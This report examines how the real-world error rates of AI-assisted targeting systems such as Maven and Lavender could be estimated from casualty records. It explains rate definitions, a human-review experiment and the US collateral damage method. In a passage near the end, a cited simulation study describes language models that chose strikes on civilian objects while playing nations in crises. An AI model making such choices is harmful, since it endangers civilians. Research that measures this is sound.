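# Measuring the Real-World Error Rate of AI-Assisted Targeting from Casualty Records

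## How strikes are chosen, where AI comes in, and what records remain

AI-assisted targeting is the use of machine-learning software to help armed forces decide what or whom to attack. The software is usually an AI decision-support system, which detects, ranks or recommends targets before people decide. The United States used one on a large scale in its 2026 war in Iran, and Israeli intelligence officers have described using others in Gaza after October 2023. Almost no armed force publishes how often such systems are wrong in use.

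Health ministries, journalists and monitoring groups practise casualty recording, which means documenting deaths individually or by incident from named sources. It is difficult for people outside the military to use these records to work out how often a targeting system is wrong, because each death follows a long chain of decisions and the attacker holds the records of most of those decisions. The difficulty depends largely on where in that chain the software is used.

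### The systems

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they ran largely on decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from data. The paper discusses tools that process intelligence separately from tools that nominate targets. This separation is useful for counting errors because a wrong name on a list of people to strike is much closer to causing a death than a truck mislabelled by an image model, which an analyst may still catch.

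Project Maven is a Pentagon programme founded in 2017 to bring AI to the US military. One of its products is the Maven Smart System, a software platform built around the tools of the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The platform puts many intelligence feeds on one map (US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024). Computer-vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Once a target is chosen, a recommendation algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Analysts can use language models to query the data in plain English.

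Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly in 2026. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, put the number of users at over 100,000 in September, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the conference where Mazol spoke, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and Poland had signed a contract for it by the end of November (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The number of users is a poor measure of how much the system is used for targeting, since people also use it for planning and for sharing intelligence with allies.

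Israel's two best-known systems are Lavender and Gospel. In press accounts, Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, while Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects, with little human oversight. The army says its tools only manage intelligence and show correlations in it. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can settle this without access to the systems.

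The Israeli army has not released user figures comparable to the Pentagon's, so evidence of how widely it uses these systems is indirect. By its own count, it had struck 15,000 targets in Gaza by 10 November 2023, after five weeks of fighting. That is more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014, but the count covers all targets, not only those AI proposed. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), an opinion article, argues that AI filled a shortage of approved targets which the chief of staff had admitted to the cabinet two days into the war. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that officers interviewed for a documentary described an AI-assisted system that found targets in data from thousands of hacked phones. The army did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the film.

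### One strike, step by step

In accounts of American and Israeli practice, a strike on a house where an army believes a militant commander is staying follows much the same outline. The Israeli account is a reconstruction by RUSI. The American account, published in the online law forum Just Security by people who served in such operations, comes mainly from counter-insurgency campaigns, and its writers warn that many of the procedures would be unworkable against a strong opponent.

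Choosing a strike begins with more data than people can look at. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. Machine-learning models therefore make the first pass over drone video, radar, satellite pictures and intercepted calls, picking out a vehicle, a face or a particular phone. The models can flag something harmless or miss something important. The footage and intercepts stay on file, along with any labels the software attached.

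Then an analyst, or the software, nominates the target. A model can give a likelihood instead of a yes or no, and the army chooses the threshold above which a person or building goes forward. A lower threshold yields more targets and more wrong ones, so two armies could run identical software and get different error rates. (RUSI repeats a press claim that the Israeli army tolerated an error rate of about 10 percent for Lavender.) This stage leaves a target file, which holds the evidence for the nomination. The target may go straight to planning or wait in a "target bank", where the evidence gets older.

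Before an attack, US forces must have positive identification, which means "reasonable certainty" that the person or object is the intended lawful target. If nobody can see a target house, the rules may require two forms of verification, such as a phone intercept and earlier intelligence about a meeting there. If a drone loses sight of a targeted person, the identification has to start again. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places, which typically includes schools and medical sites. Software can match faces, voices and phones during identification, and in Maven human analysts are responsible for validating the software's labels. Press accounts from Gaza describe human checks that took less than a minute.

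When this step fails, the result is misidentification, a strike on a person or object that the attacker wrongly judged to be a lawful target. The cause may be an error made much earlier in the targeting process. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a girls' school next to a military compound in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities reported between 155 and more than 175 deaths, and an initial US inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes the strike to faulty historical data and so to human error. An opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus notes that the Pentagon has not disclosed what part AI played.

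Planners next assess the risk to people nearby. In the US method, they draw a radius around the aim point, with its size depending on the weapon, and look for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they try a different weapon, a delayed fuse, another angle of attack or another aim point. If civilians are still at risk, the method produces a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of how many may be killed or injured. AI tools can now do part of this work; RUSI's 2026 list of AI-enabled targeting tasks includes it, and the Israeli army says its models generate such estimates. In Gaza the forecast is called *naza*, from the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. *'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) reports that some of the soldiers interviewed had calculated how many innocents were likely to die in each house. Whether a person or a model produces the estimate, it leaves a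 number that one could later compare with the number of people killed.

The expected number of civilian deaths helps determine who may approve the strike. In Just Security's illustration, two expected deaths might require a one-star general. In Gaza, according to press reports that RUSI cites, commanders worked with fixed allowances of 15 to 20 civilian deaths for a low-ranking militant and over 100 for a senior commander. A military lawyer may review the case, although RUSI doubts that one examined every strike closely in the first months of the war. The software has no formal role in the approval, but it may have determined which targets reached the approver and in what order. This step leaves a record of the approval, with the approver's name or at least rank.

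The attack can follow very quickly once a person approves the target. After talks with Palantir's staff in May 2026, the defence publisher Janes reported that parts of the Maven software can then connect sensor to weapon automatically. Strikes on targets that appear without warning leave little time for all the earlier steps, which worsens the estimate of civilian deaths, among other things. The attack leaves a log entry with the time, place and weapon, and often video from the aircraft.

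Two checks should follow a strike. A battle damage assessment determines whether the strike destroyed the target, and a collateral damage assessment determines what harm it did outside the target. Both may use AI to go through new imagery. The military can use these checks to find errors that earlier steps missed. RUSI argues that the findings should go back into the models so that they don't keep repeating their mistakes. Press reporting on Lavender includes a claim that the Israeli army abolished damage assessments for junior militants. If so, the record that would reveal an error does not exist for a large class of strikes.

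### Why a civilian death is not by itself an error

The law of armed conflict does not forbid every attack that kills civilians. Three of its rules matter here. Distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians or at no specific target. Precautions require the attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and limit harm to others. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A court would judge proportionality by what the commander knew, or should have known, when ordering the strike, and would use the actual number of dead only as evidence of whether the commander's judgement was reasonable. Just Security concedes that the comparison between harm and advantage is highly subjective.

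Civilian deaths incidental to an attack on a military target are collateral damage, and they can happen even when everything works as intended. Suppose officers expect a strike on a commander to kill two civilians, a general approves it, and the strike kills the commander and two civilians. The identification and the forecast were both correct, but two civilians are added to the casualty list. Now suppose the software flags a man who has nothing to do with any armed group, and a bomb kills him alone at home. The casualty list grows by one, while the military's log records a dead militant and no civilian harm. Counting civilian deaths as errors would make the correct strike look twice as bad as the mistaken one.

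An error can also be missing from casualty records because nobody died, as when the target has left and the house is empty. If his neighbours or family are inside, the strike kills them instead. Abraham and Szor write that in many cases in Gaza the target turned out not to have been there. The software may have identified him correctly but given the wrong location, or a person may have relied on an old one.

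A strike's lawfulness also does not show whether its target was correctly identified. An officer can be reasonably certain and still be mistaken, in which case the strike may be lawful. A system might also identify fighters very reliably while commanders accept so many deaths around each one that the strikes are unlawful. Ben Daniel complains that the law examines attacks one at a time and so reveals almost nothing about the overall result when an army produces targets by the thousand. Others do apply the law to a whole system. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Woodcock and Rehak discuss an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel's complaint has some force for measurement, because an error rate requires a count over many strikes, which a ruling on one strike does not supply.

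### Who holds which records

The attacking military holds nearly everything that came before the explosion. Outsiders hold most of what they can learn after it.

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target file | Attacking military | Why someone judged this a lawful target | Whether the judgement was right |
| Collateral damage estimate | Attacking military | How many civilian deaths planners expected | How many followed |
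| Strike log and video | Attacking military | Time, place, weapon | The names of the dead |
| Post-strike assessment | Attacking military, if it made one | Damage and harm visible to the attacker | People under rubble or inside buildings |
| Casualty list | Health ministries, monitoring groups, journalists | Who died, and sometimes where | Who the target was, and often whether the dead were fighters |
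| Satellite damage survey | UN bodies, researchers | Which buildings a war destroyed | Who was inside, and why a building came under attack |

Finding an error rate would require matching rows from the top of this table with rows from the bottom, strike by strike. The military could do this. RUSI observes that the Israeli army could fairly easily verify the deaths from a given strike using journalists' reports, the Gaza Health Ministry and its own constant surveillance, but that there was no sign of it trying to learn from its strikes in this way. Outsiders cannot match the records, because armies mostly release totals. The totals are also imprecise. For the Iran campaign, Stanley spoke of 13,000 targets, while Foreign Policy In Focus counts 13,500 strikes, nearly all with Maven's support. One target can take several strikes, and neither figure comes with a list of places and times. Even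 less is public about whether the logs record the software's part in each strike.

Access to the military's records would not be enough to establish the error rate. A dead man may be logged as a militant only because the target file that led to the strike listed him as one. The label can also be added after he is killed. One Israeli intelligence source told the magazine +972 and its partners that people "are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death".

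Outsiders have partly joined the two kinds of record for Gaza, but they depended on a leak to do it. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, used a secret Israeli intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them and was certain of 7,330. According to a source who knew the database, each certain death was linked to a specific piece of intelligence. The Health Ministry's toll was then about 53,000 and did not separate fighters from civilians. The journalists compared the two totals. The army did not dispute the findings at first but later called the figures incorrect.

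This gives an estimate of the civilian share of deaths. It covers the whole war and combines deaths from air strikes with deaths from shooting on the ground, and targets proposed by software with targets people found themselves. The journalists received the numbers without the names or the intelligence behind them, so they could not check any of the 7,330 entries against the ministry's list or trace any of them to a particular strike.

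## What an error rate is when the system recommends targets

The civilian share of Gaza's dead is not an error rate for Lavender or any other system. An error rate is a fraction whose size depends heavily on the denominator. Writers on AI targeting use "error rate" for at least four different fractions, which can range from 1 percent to more than 70 percent for the same system.

Suppose software sorts people into suspected members of an armed group and everyone else. Precision is the share of flagged people who really are members, so 1 minus precision is the share flagged wrongly. The false-positive rate has the same numerator, the number of people wrongly flagged, but its denominator is all non-members, the great majority of whom the software never flagged. An army could calculate both error rates before carrying out any strikes.

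Once strikes begin, one can count the misidentifications, whether of a person or of a place, and divide by all strikes. This is misidentification per strike. The harm rate per strike is the share of strikes that kill or injure civilians, whether or not the target was the right one. (The same name can also mean the average number of civilians killed per strike, which is not a share and can exceed 1.)

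### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 adults, 10,000 belong to an armed group. Software flags 90 percent of the members and 1 percent of the non-members, which is 9,000 members and 9,900 non-members. The list has 18,900 names, and its precision is 9,000 ÷ 18,900, or about 48 percent. More than half the names are wrong, although the software passed over 99 percent of non-members.

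This happens because non-members outnumber members 99 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more names than a high success rate among members. In general:

precision = (share of members found × number of members) ÷ (share of members found × number of members + false-positive rate × number of non-members)

For 90 percent of the people on this list to be members, with the same 9,000 members included, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent. Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all people sorted correctly, is not a useful measure here because it is 98.9 percent for this software and 99 percent for software that flags nobody.

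If lowering the threshold lets the software find 95 percent of members but makes it flag 3 percent of non-members, the list grows to 39,200 names and its precision falls to 24 percent. Only 500 of the 20,300 added names belong to members. When an army runs short of targets and lowers the threshold, the names it adds are usually much less likely to belong to members than the names already on the list, and an average over the whole list doesn't show this difference.

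Suppose the army picks 1,000 names at random from the first list and bombs each person's home without any further check. On average, 476 are members and 524 are not. Suppose also that 50 of the members are out when the bomb falls, the other 950 people targeted are at home, and 240 of the strikes on members' homes kill or injure bystanders.

| Rate | Formula | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
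| 1 minus precision | Non-members flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 9,900 ÷ 18,900 = 52% |
| False-positive rate | Non-members flagged ÷ all non-members | 9,900 ÷ 990,000 = 1% |
| Misidentification per strike | Strikes on the wrong person or place ÷ all strikes | (524 + 50) ÷ 1,000 = 57% |
| Harm rate per strike | Strikes that kill or injure civilians ÷ all strikes | (524 + 240) ÷ 1,000 = 76% |

Even with a perfect target list, about half of the strikes would still harm civilians if bystanders were harmed as often as before. Casualty records are direct evidence only of the harm rate.

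### The 10 percent reported for Lavender

The best-known error rate for a targeting system is the 10 percent attributed to Lavender. It comes from Abraham's interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. His magazine shared their accounts with the Guardian, as Fortune (2024) noted, and Ynetnews relayed the Guardian's version to Israeli readers. The many reports of the figure all trace back to those interviews.

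According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that the system was right in 90 percent of cases. About two weeks into the war, the army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. The remaining 10 percent is 1 minus precision, because the staff checked only people the system had selected. RUSI calls it a "misidentification rate", which suggests a share of strikes, but it is a share of the names checked.

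The officers said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza, which had 2.3 million people, and marked as many as 37,000 of them. If a tenth of those were wrong, Lavender wrongly flagged about 3,700 of well over two million non-members, a false-positive rate of less than 0.2 percent. A defender of the system could quote that rate for the same list that a critic would say was 10 percent wrong. Neither figure covers the members Lavender missed, because the checkers sampled only people it had already flagged.

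It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. In one passage, Abraham describes the test as identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas". In another, he describes the 10 percent counted as errors as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing. These standards are very different because Hamas also ran a government with police officers and civil defence workers. One officer asked whether someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, counts as an operative. A source who had worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If the checkers used a similarly loose definition, some of the 90 percent counted as correct were civilians.

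The check might also have missed another kind of mistake. Officer B., a senior user of Lavender, said that most of its errors happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone unrelated. A check on whether the named man belonged to Hamas could pass such an entry, even though the bomb would kill the person holding the phone.

Even with a perfect definition, a sample of several hundred leaves a fair amount of uncertainty. If the checkers found 30 errors among 300 names, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 7 to 14 percent (by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions). With 50 errors among 500, it would be about 8 to 13 percent. These intervals account only for chance in which names were sampled. They are valid only if the sample was random, the checkers made no mistakes, and the system went on being used in the same way.

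The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes this account. In its written reply to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it lists operatives eligible for attack. The IDF also denied using any AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and said analysts must independently verify each target. The reply does not include an alternative error rate.

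The army's denial that it uses prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture that Abraham quotes. Speaking at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. The officer said that the army ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

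The dispute also affects how to interpret the 10 percent figure. If the army is right, 10 percent is the error rate of a working file that analysts later corrected, and a smaller share of strikes targeted misidentified people. If the officers are right, the only later check on a junior suspect's identity was whether the voice on the phone was a man's, which could not catch a man who had been wrongly marked.

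### Why 10 percent of 37,000 is not a death count

Multiplying the two published numbers gives 3,700, but this is not a reliable estimate of how many innocent people were killed because of Lavender. Sampling error alone would give a range of about 2,600 to 5,200, and the other problems are larger.

The 37,000 figure is a peak. B. said the number changed all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative, and that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold. When the definition was broad, the machine flagged civil defence workers and police. No one has published the threshold that applied when the checkers drew their sample. If, for illustration, that threshold covered 20,000 names with 10 percent wrong, and a looser one later added 17,000 names with 30 percent wrong, the full list would contain 7,100 wrong names, or 19 percent.

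Many people on the list were probably never hit. B. said that they "took out thousands of people". Another officer, explaining why a cancelled strike hardly mattered, said there were always another 36,000 waiting. A third claimed that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two. The leaked Israeli database also suggests this, since by May 2025 the army believed it had killed about 8,900 militants by any means, far fewer than the 37,000 people on the list. If the army struck 5,000 people from the list and a tenth were misidentified, that would be 500 people, but nobody outside the army knows whether 5,000 is close to the real number.

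Bystanders push the number of civilian deaths the other way, and by far more. One officer described a hypothetical house with one operative and ten civilians. In 100 such strikes, with 10 percent of the targets wrongly marked, the bombs would kill 90 operatives, 10 wrongly marked men and 1,000 other people. Halving Lavender's error rate would spare 5 of the wrongly marked men and none of the other 1,000. The collateral damage estimates for such houses also contain errors.

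Location is a separate source of error. A strike on Al-Bureij refugee camp on 17 October 2023 targeted Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander. An intelligence source told Abraham that the army had only an imprecise location for Nofal and authorised the killing of about 300 civilians. A resident counted 16 to 18 destroyed houses. The strike would still count as a success in a measure of Lavender's precision, because Nofal was a Hamas commander.

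### Detection scores for Maven and earlier US systems

The published figures for American systems mostly concern finding objects in images, which happens several steps before a strike. The reports that give these figures also don't specify which fraction "accuracy" refers to.

The earliest accuracy figure is from December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the programme's first algorithm went to the Middle East to analyse video from ScanEagle drones. After a week of combat trials, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy.

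The reported figure is much worse for Somalia, where the Maven team fielded algorithms at about the same time. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, says that special operators there found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, and it once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even then, more than half of its detections were wrong.

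The figures from the Middle East and Somalia may come from equally good software. If 80 percent means that the algorithm correctly labeled most objects in the picture, it could still have drawn boxes around many things that were not objects of interest. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early algorithms were "picking up everything". The algorithms also assessed each video frame separately, so a box would appear and vanish from one moment to the next.

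In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target recognition program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reports that the program did well under perfect conditions, but after a subtle change it was right only about 25 percent of the time, while its own confidence score was 90 percent. (Air Force Times has since repeated the result as one from "real conditions", but the original report describes a test.) This gap is a failure of calibration, meaning that the program's scores did not match how often it was right. An army that set its threshold at 90 percent confidence would have expected one recommendation in ten to be wrong, when about three in four were.

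The most quoted Maven figures date from early 2024. York (2024), in *NYT*, relays them from Bloomberg: soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, Maven about 60 percent, and Maven in snow only 30 percent. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also reports accuracy dropping below 30 percent but links the drop to desert terrain. Taken at face value, 60 percent is the share of tanks that Maven recognised. The other 40 percent would then be tanks it missed, which does not kill civilians. The figure does not measure how often Maven labelled something like a farmer's tractor as a tank, which is the number that matters for misidentification.

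More recent official statements describe procedures and general quality. The NGA, the US agency that took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, says on its page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that the software tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". By 2025 the agency had formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which describes how a model performs and where it should be used. It had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, according to MeriTalk. The agency therefore presumably has current scores. The 2024 figures are a poor guide to Maven in 2026, because the platform has since gained language models and image recognition has improved quickly.

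### Why a test score is not a field error rate

Even a current and well-defined test score would not carry over directly to war, because the mix of things a system sees there differs from the mix in a test. Suppose a detector recognises 90 percent of tanks and mislabels 5 percent of everything else as tanks. On a test set of 10,000 images, half of them with tanks, it marks 4,500 tanks and 250 other things, so 95 percent of its detections are right. On 10,000 images from a real front, of which 100 show a tank, the same detector with the same error rates marks 90 tanks and 495 other things, so only 15 percent of its detections are right.

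Conditions also change. Airwars lists snow, dense foliage and decoys among the things that hinder Maven, and an enemy uses decoys deliberately. Manson described a later effort to recognise Chinese ships from small unmanned boats, in which sea spray on the lens could interrupt the tracking. People also behave differently in war. One of Abraham's sources said Gazans change phones constantly, so a model trained on peacetime phone records would probably do worse as the war went on. Lavender's check was better in this respect than most laboratory tests because the checkers used names from the actual war, but it reflected conditions at only one point early in the war.

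A recognition test does not cover everything that can put a bomb in the wrong place. For example, The Decoder also connects the strike on the school in Minab to faulty databases. A detector that correctly drew a box around the building would not have prevented that strike.

Another limitation of some language model tests is that they measure which targets a model chooses from a list of options, not how often it mistakes a school for a barracks. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 played nations choosing military actions. All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The mean simulated civilian toll that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in early turns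 to 27.7 in late ones. Drinkall does not claim that these results predict how systems adapted for military use will behave. They are useful for comparing models, and the difference between Llama and Gemini is large enough to show that the choice of model matters.

### What human review does to the rate

The final error rate depends on both the software and the people who review its flags. Review lowers the share of wrong targets only if reviewers reject a larger share of the wrong flags than of the right ones. In the invented example, rejecting 80 percent of the 9,900 wrong flags and 10 percent of the 9,000 right ones would leave 1,980 wrong and 8,100 right, raising precision from 48 to 80 percent. Rejecting a tenth of all flags at random would shorten the list without changing its precision. If half the wrong flags were women, a check of sex alone, like the one described for Lavender, would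 remove that half but leave every wrongly flagged man on the list.

Accounts of how people review the recommended targets are mixed. Kraus quotes an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with Maven's algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In reporting from 2023 and 2024, Manson also found that humans took part at six points in the targeting cycle. Computers were replacing them at three and leaving them to supervise at a fourth, though a commander still made the final decision to strike. According to GZERO Media (2026), the platform went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it had language models, and Manson believes that the ability to cross-check them is quietly eroding. Officer B. described spending 20 seconds on each Lavender target. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) say the early reports of reviews lasting seconds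 were likely incorrect. They cite a Washington Post investigation and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had accepted.

The main worry about reviewers is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The opposite is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Both can kill people. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down.

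Their paper reports an experiment on automation bias among future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, which they could tell from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden. The cadet answered, then usually saw a recommendation and could change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing" or was still being tested, and whether it was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in a nine-country survey in 2022.

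The analysis of errors covered the five easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds (20 of 516), and the comparison group did so in 9.0 percent (143 of 1,592). These totals include rounds in which the AI was right, when nobody could make this mistake. Counting only rounds with wrong advice roughly doubles the rates. The researchers' estimates, adjusted for age, sex, skill at the task and experience with AI, were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the others (15.0 to 21.3).

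The cadets' advantage seems real, but part of it may come from the task rather than their attitude to machines. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this. Cadets also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when testing had been extensive and in 4.6 percent when it had not. The comparison group treated the two cases almost the same.

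The result for aversion is harder to interpret. The paper reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the comparison group in 45.1 percent. The cadets' figure is a percentage of 516 rounds. That is close to the number of all easier rounds in which they had advice from an AI, and the advice was right in about half of those. Taken literally, the figure would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. More probably, it includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice, so there was nothing to change.

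The 8.3 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of how often officers approve wrong targets. The participants were students who had volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and no one's life depended on their answers. They also gave their own answer before seeing the machine's, whereas an analyst using Maven or Lavender starts from the machine's suggestion. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the software raised no alert.

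The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time, which gave participants a reason to stay alert. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. B.'s account of Lavender fits that finding. B. said the officers at first checked for mistakes by the machine, but once they saw that it was right most of the time, they checked only that the target was a man.

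## How the US military forecasts civilian deaths before a strike

The US military uses a standard method to produce the collateral damage estimate, its forecast of civilian casualties before a strike. But the method assumes the target was correctly identified. If an analyst or software has picked the wrong building, the forecast can be zero even if the strike kills everyone inside.

The fullest public account of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces numbered CJCSI 3160.01B. The Pentagon at first restricted it to official readers and later released it. The first version, issued in 2009 under the same title, merged a manual on estimating damage with a separate policy on places that forces must not strike.

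Less is public about the versions after 2015. The Pentagon told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that version C, which is classified, no longer includes numerical limits on expected civilian casualties. A syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites version E, dated 31 July 2024, as the basis for a five-day course in August 2026 that trains analysts in the method and requires a SECRET clearance. The document's title has barely changed since 2009, so the general approach has probably survived, but the thresholds and formulas may be different now. The details below come from the 2015 version.

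### The no-strike list

Each regional command keeps its own no-strike list in a shared military database. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort protected facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, prisons, dams, and plants that could release toxic chemicals. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, power and water supplies, banks, and police and fire stations.

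A school loses its protection and becomes a lawful target if fighters store weapons there. A hospital may too, but only after its occupants ignore a warning. Normally the regional commander, or someone the commander designates, must take the site off the list before anyone can strike it. Forces may skip this step if intelligence confirms the military use and time is short, or if troops are under fire from the building.

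The list only helps if someone has entered a place correctly. The Defense Intelligence Agency looks for wrong coordinates, duplicate identifiers and wrong category codes, and the software that helps with damage estimates needs an accurate outline of each building. A school or hospital inside a military base must have its own record, separate from the base, and staff must assume that it serves civilians unless they have confirmed otherwise. (This rule bears on cases like the school in Minab.)

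Commands should use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if intelligence shows no sign of change in the area. An analyst with only older images has to tell the commander about the added risk. Even recent imagery can miss a change in how a building is used, because a barracks that has become a clinic may look much the same from above.

### Five questions and a radius

The method consists of five questions that staff must answer before attacking any target:

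1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected places or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could another weapon, or another way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is that harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does the decision need to go to a higher commander?

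To find out who is within range, analysts use the collateral effects radius. This is the distance from the point of impact beyond which the risk to civilians falls below a set threshold. It covers both the warhead's effects and how far off the strike might land. The second part combines two errors:

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

Delivery error is the radius around the aim point within which 90 percent of the weapons should land. Target location error is a similar radius for uncertainty in the target's coordinates. If the delivery error were 6 metres and the location error 8 metres (invented figures), the total error would be √(36 + 64), or 10 metres. The formula covers uncertainty about where the intended building is, but not the chance that it is the wrong building.

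Analysts draw the radius around the aim point or the outline of the target, and the area inside is the collateral hazard area. If the radius is 80 metres and the nearest house is 100 metres away, the house is outside the hazard area and the result is "low". If the house is 60 metres away, the result is "high". For a moving vehicle, analysts have to judge where it will be when the weapon explodes and measure the distance from there.

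The radii are in tables on a classified military network. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the tables round values up to keep estimates cautious. Outsiders know the procedure but cannot recompute the estimate for a particular strike.

### The five levels

The analysis has five levels, each more specific about the weapon than the one before. A low result ends the analysis and allows the strike under that level's conditions, but after a high result the analyst usually moves to the next level.

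| Level | What the analyst assumes about the weapon | Condition for a low result | What a low result allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any non-nuclear weapon | No civilian site where a person in the open has a 10% or greater chance of a serious wound | Almost any non-nuclear weapon |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Same as level 1 | Precision-guided weapons only |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuse | Same as level 1 | That warhead, or a guided one with a smaller radius |
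| 4 | A particular warhead, usually exploding underground or inside the target | No civilian building above the 1% threshold for structural damage | That warhead, usually with a delayed fuse |
| 5 | The weapon chosen at earlier levels | Estimated casualties at or below the cut-off value | That weapon, sometimes only by day or by night |

At level 1 the analyst also checks that someone has identified the target, that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it, and whether it is "dual-use", meaning it has both a military and a civilian function. Dual-use targets and targets where the enemy is holding civilians as human shields always need the casualty estimate at level 5.

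Levels 2 and 3 restrict the choice of weapon to shrink the hazard area. A bomb with a delayed fuse, for example, can bury itself before it explodes, so the main danger to people nearby is flying earth and debris instead of metal fragments. Each restriction has a drawback for the attacker, such as the risk that a buried bomb may not destroy the target.

The threshold for the first three levels is a less than 10 percent chance of a serious wound to a person standing unprotected in a summer-weight uniform on open, rolling ground. A serious wound is one that needs treatment at a medical facility. A strike with a low result can therefore still hurt people. If 20 people stood just beyond the radius and each had a 9 percent chance of a serious wound, the strike would seriously wound 1.8 of them on average, but the analysis would end without a casualty estimate. The real risk at that distance is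 usually smaller, because the radius includes a margin for error and the tables round it up.

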